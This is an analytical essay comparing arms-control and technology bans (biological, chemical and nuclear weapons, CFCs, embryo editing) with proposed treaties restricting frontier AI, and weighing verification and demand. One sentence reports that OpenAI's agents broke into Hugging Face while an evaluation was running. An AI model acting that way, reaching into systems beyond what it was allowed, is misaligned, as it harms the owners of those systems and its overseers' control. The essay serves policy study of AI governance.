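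In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the full scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only after one senior scientist defected in 1989 and another in 1992. This is a warning for any AI treaty that relies on whistleblowers, since the organization behind the program had tens of thousands of employees and ran for 16 years before anyone exposed it.

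The lack of inspections also made it hard for a country to prove that it was complying. In the late 1960s the United States spread false hints that it had a secret biological weapons program. This may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the American program never ended, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists.

Negotiators spent the 1990s working on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would miss cheaters and worried that it would expose companies' secrets. The convention's members are still discussing verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) said in September that a working group had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a conference in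 2027.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a purpose test with lists of chemicals. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds an amount that fits that purpose. Inspectors use the lists to decide where to look. Sarin, which has almost no peaceful uses, is on the strictest list, while phosgene, a First World War poison gas that factories now use to make plastics, is on the loosest.

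Inspectors from the treaty's organization, the OPCW, visit declared plants, and they watched members destroy their stockpiles. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. Members can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at very short notice, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine in further attacks. Chlorine, which cities use to purify water, isn't on the convention's lists of controlled chemicals, but using it in these attacks was still a violation because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's membership rights in April 2021, but Russia used its vetoes at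 the Security Council to protect the Syrian government. Inspectors were good at verifying the destruction of declared chemicals, but they had much less power over a government that lied and had Russia's protection.

### Nuclear energy

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets all its members use nuclear energy for civil purposes, but only five of them may have nuclear weapons. The others must let the IAEA check that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors count fuel, seal containers and take dust samples that can reveal how far a plant has enriched uranium.

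These checks matter because civil and military programs overlap. Enriching natural uranium to the 5% suitable for a power station takes more than three-quarters of the work needed to reach the 90% typical of bombs, so a country with a large civil program has a considerable head start toward a bomb.

India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1974 it exploded a device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied, and described the test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Some engineers at the time seriously proposed digging canals with nuclear explosives, so the description wasn't absurd, but the test also showed that India could build a bomb. Canada had relied on a promise that the reactor would be used only for peaceful purposes, which let India decide what counted as peaceful. The treaty avoids this problem by forbidding members without nuclear weapons from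 making any nuclear explosive, for any purpose. After the test, supplier countries formed a group to restrict nuclear exports. India openly tested weapons in 1998.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason the number is lower than he feared, along with American and Soviet pressure and the protection both countries offered their allies.

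Nuclear inspections have had serious failures. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret program in 2002. Iran accepted strict limits and inspections in 2015, and the IAEA found that it was complying. But the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran then gradually stopped complying. An AI treaty could collapse the same way even if its inspectors did their jobs well.

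### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the CFCs that manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans. It bans specific substances, regardless of what the owner intends to do with them. But a country can get an exemption for a use that is essential to health, safety or the functioning of society and has no feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers that used CFCs qualified for years, until companies developed replacements.

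Countries report their own production and trade, and the treaty has no routine inspections. Members restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members, and a fund helps poorer countries pay for the change. Substitutes made the ban much easier to accept. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. CFCs provided only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell the replacements.

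Countries have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, were rising even though countries claimed to produce almost none. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. The scientists could measure the gas in the air without access to a factory, but AI training leaves no comparable trace.

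### Cloning and editing human embryos

No worldwide treaty bans human reproductive cloning or heritable genome editing, which makes genetic changes that children can inherit. Dozens of countries forbid one or both. Britain lets licensed scientists edit or clone embryos for research but forbids anyone to implant them to start a pregnancy. Regulators license clinics and laboratories, and the profession relies on ethics committees, funders and journals to discourage forbidden work.

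In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Chinese rules prohibited such experiments but set no specific criminal penalty, and investigators found that He had forged an ethics approval. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally, and China later made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos.

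The authorities learned what He Jiankui had done largely because he wanted recognition. Someone who only wanted a healthy or unusual child might have kept quiet. The ban has mostly held because few people have a reason to break it. Testing embryos during IVF already lets most couples avoid passing on a serious inherited disease, and cloning often fails in animals. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a human clone. But demand for editing may be growing, since several American start-ups announced plans in 2025 to develop it.

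Some scientists are trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror images of normal biological molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognize them. In December 2024, 38 scientists called in the journal *Science* for a halt to work toward such bacteria unless strong evidence shows they would be safe. Their proposal would still allow research on mirror-image molecules for medicines. Like the Statement on Superintelligence, it forbids something nobody has built and puts the burden of proof on those who want to build it. But the scientists thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, and hardly anyone expects to make much money from them.

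### What made the bans easier to keep

The five bans had different advantages.

| Ban | Visible or scarce input | Acceptable substitute | Weak demand for the forbidden form | Few producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No | Other weapons | In most countries, but not the Soviet Union | No |
| Chemical weapons | Partly, through the lists | Other weapons | In most armies, but not Syria's | No |
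| Nuclear weapons | Yes | An ally's protection, for some countries | No | Yes |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | No, but scientists can measure the gases in the air | Yes | Only after substitutes appeared | Yes |
| Cloning and embryo editing | No | IVF and embryo testing | Yes, so far | No |

None of these conditions was necessary in every case. The nuclear treaty limited the number of nuclear-armed countries despite strong demand, because bomb material is scarce and hard to make. The ozone treaty stopped a profitable business because the few producers had something else to sell. The biological convention had little in its favor except weak demand, and it failed badly when a powerful country wanted the weapons. Five cases are too few to show how much each condition contributed, but they suggest that a ban needs a way to detect cheating unless almost nobody wants to cheat.

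AI is easier to restrict because few companies can make the advanced chips used to train it. But this advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient, whereas a bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A country also has to make more material for each new bomb, while anyone with a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing.

Frontier AI also has few producers, though many people can run the open models that already exist. Whether there is an acceptable substitute depends on the user. A biologist may be happy with AlphaFold, but an employer who wants to replace a department with software won't accept a tool that the same department has to supervise.

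Demand is the condition that AI most clearly fails. General agents already have customers, and several companies and the American president want superintelligence.

### When the forbidden product is the main product

A chemical company makes money from phosgene by selling it to make plastics, not from its use as a weapon. It can therefore support a ban on chemical weapons and help inspectors, as long as the inspectors protect its trade secrets. Vaccine makers and fertility clinics are in much the same position. The leading AI companies are not, because a tool-only rule would forbid the general, autonomous systems they most want to sell. Aguirre says they are racing for a large share of the world's $100 trillion yearly output.

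The ban on CFCs is the closest precedent because it also restricted a product that companies were selling, and they resisted it at first. But CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and it could sell substitutes to the same customers, whereas much of OpenAI's future depends on the product it would have to give up. If a law allowed companies to sell only tools, none would lose business to a rival's agents, and some might accept the law for that reason. They would still lose the revenue from replacing workers instead of assisting them.

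AI companies also use the same chips and methods to make the systems these proposals would permit and the ones they would forbid. Uranium enrichment poses a similar problem up to a point, but a plant has to enrich uranium further to make bomb material, and an inspector can measure the result. Turning a chatbot into an agent may take only a few dozen lines of code.

Banning AI systems according to their purpose wouldn't help much, because the danger doesn't depend on bad intentions. OpenAI was running an evaluation when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it would have passed any test of whether its purpose was peaceful. An AI ban has to forbid systems by their properties or by the computation they use, as the Montreal Protocol forbids ozone-depleting substances. Exemptions can then depend on purpose. The protocol's exemptions are a useful model because they end when a good alternative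 appears.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weaker precedent for a ban on superintelligence than it seems. It let the five strongest nuclear powers keep their weapons, which gave them a reason to enforce it against others. A ban on superintelligence would require the leading countries to give up what they are trying to build.

### What comparisons with arms control conclude

Aguirre's examples are all existing limits, so they leave out the technologies that governments tried and failed to control. Vaynman and Volpe include such failures in *Dual Use Deception*, a study of 24 technologies that countries have used to arm themselves. For each technology, they asked how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armies and companies use it.

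When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need more access. If the technology is also widespread, that access exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe say that technologies with both problems are in the "dead zone", where they place five, at least in recent decades: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and spacecraft. Biotechnology was the only one of the five that countries agreed to limit in that period, and its treaty has no means of verification. Nuclear technology has the first problem but not the second. In 1967 West German officials worried that nuclear inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but not that they would learn about the rest of West Germany's defenses.

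Space weapons became harder to ban as they became harder to tell apart from civilian spacecraft. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. At the time, American intelligence agencies were confident that they could tell a weapon from a scientific satellite. By the late 1970s, a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States refused. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. AI coding agents raise the same difficulty because they can repair software or break into it.

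Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone too, and conclude that efforts to control it face "insurmountable challenges". Their argument is a serious objection to a tool-only rule, because inspectors would have to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones that look much the same. It is a weaker objection to a compute cap. A cap applies to civilian and military projects alike, so inspectors only have to measure the computation, though this could still expose secrets.

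Their study also describes a more hopeful case. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a ballistic missile freeze, partly because the Soviet space program used the same rockets and launch sites as the military. By the early 1970s space rockets had become larger and distinct from missiles, which sat in underground silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. A regulator could try to create a similar difference in AI, for example by licensing only designs that can't plan over many steps. So far the industry has moved the other way, with one general model doing work that once took many separate systems.

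Wasil and colleagues are more optimistic that AI agreements can copy what worked elsewhere, including inspections, shared benefits for members, and technical staff who keep the rules up to date. They expect countries to accept more intrusive inspections the more dangerous they think the technology is. They also point out that requiring consensus can paralyze an agreement. Russia, for example, has blocked updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates exports of weapons and dual-use technology. MIRI's treaty could deadlock in the same way because it gives the United States and China vetoes.

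Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a data center is as visible as a missile silo, but the work inside is as hard to classify as biotechnology research. He expects better monitoring to lead rivals to restrict access, because the data that reveals a forbidden training run can also reveal how a rival organizes its research. Those restrictions would leave more doubt about compliance and lead to demands for even more access.

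Daley also warns that technology can't settle how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The countries couldn't agree, so the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. Daley thinks a more realistic first agreement on AI would require countries to declare large training runs but not to limit them.

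Vaynman and Volpe also suggest regulating what countries do with AI instead of what they may possess. Outsiders can often observe an attack more easily than classify a model. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that countries could respond only after the damage was done. This might be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would not protect against a superintelligence that people could no longer stop.
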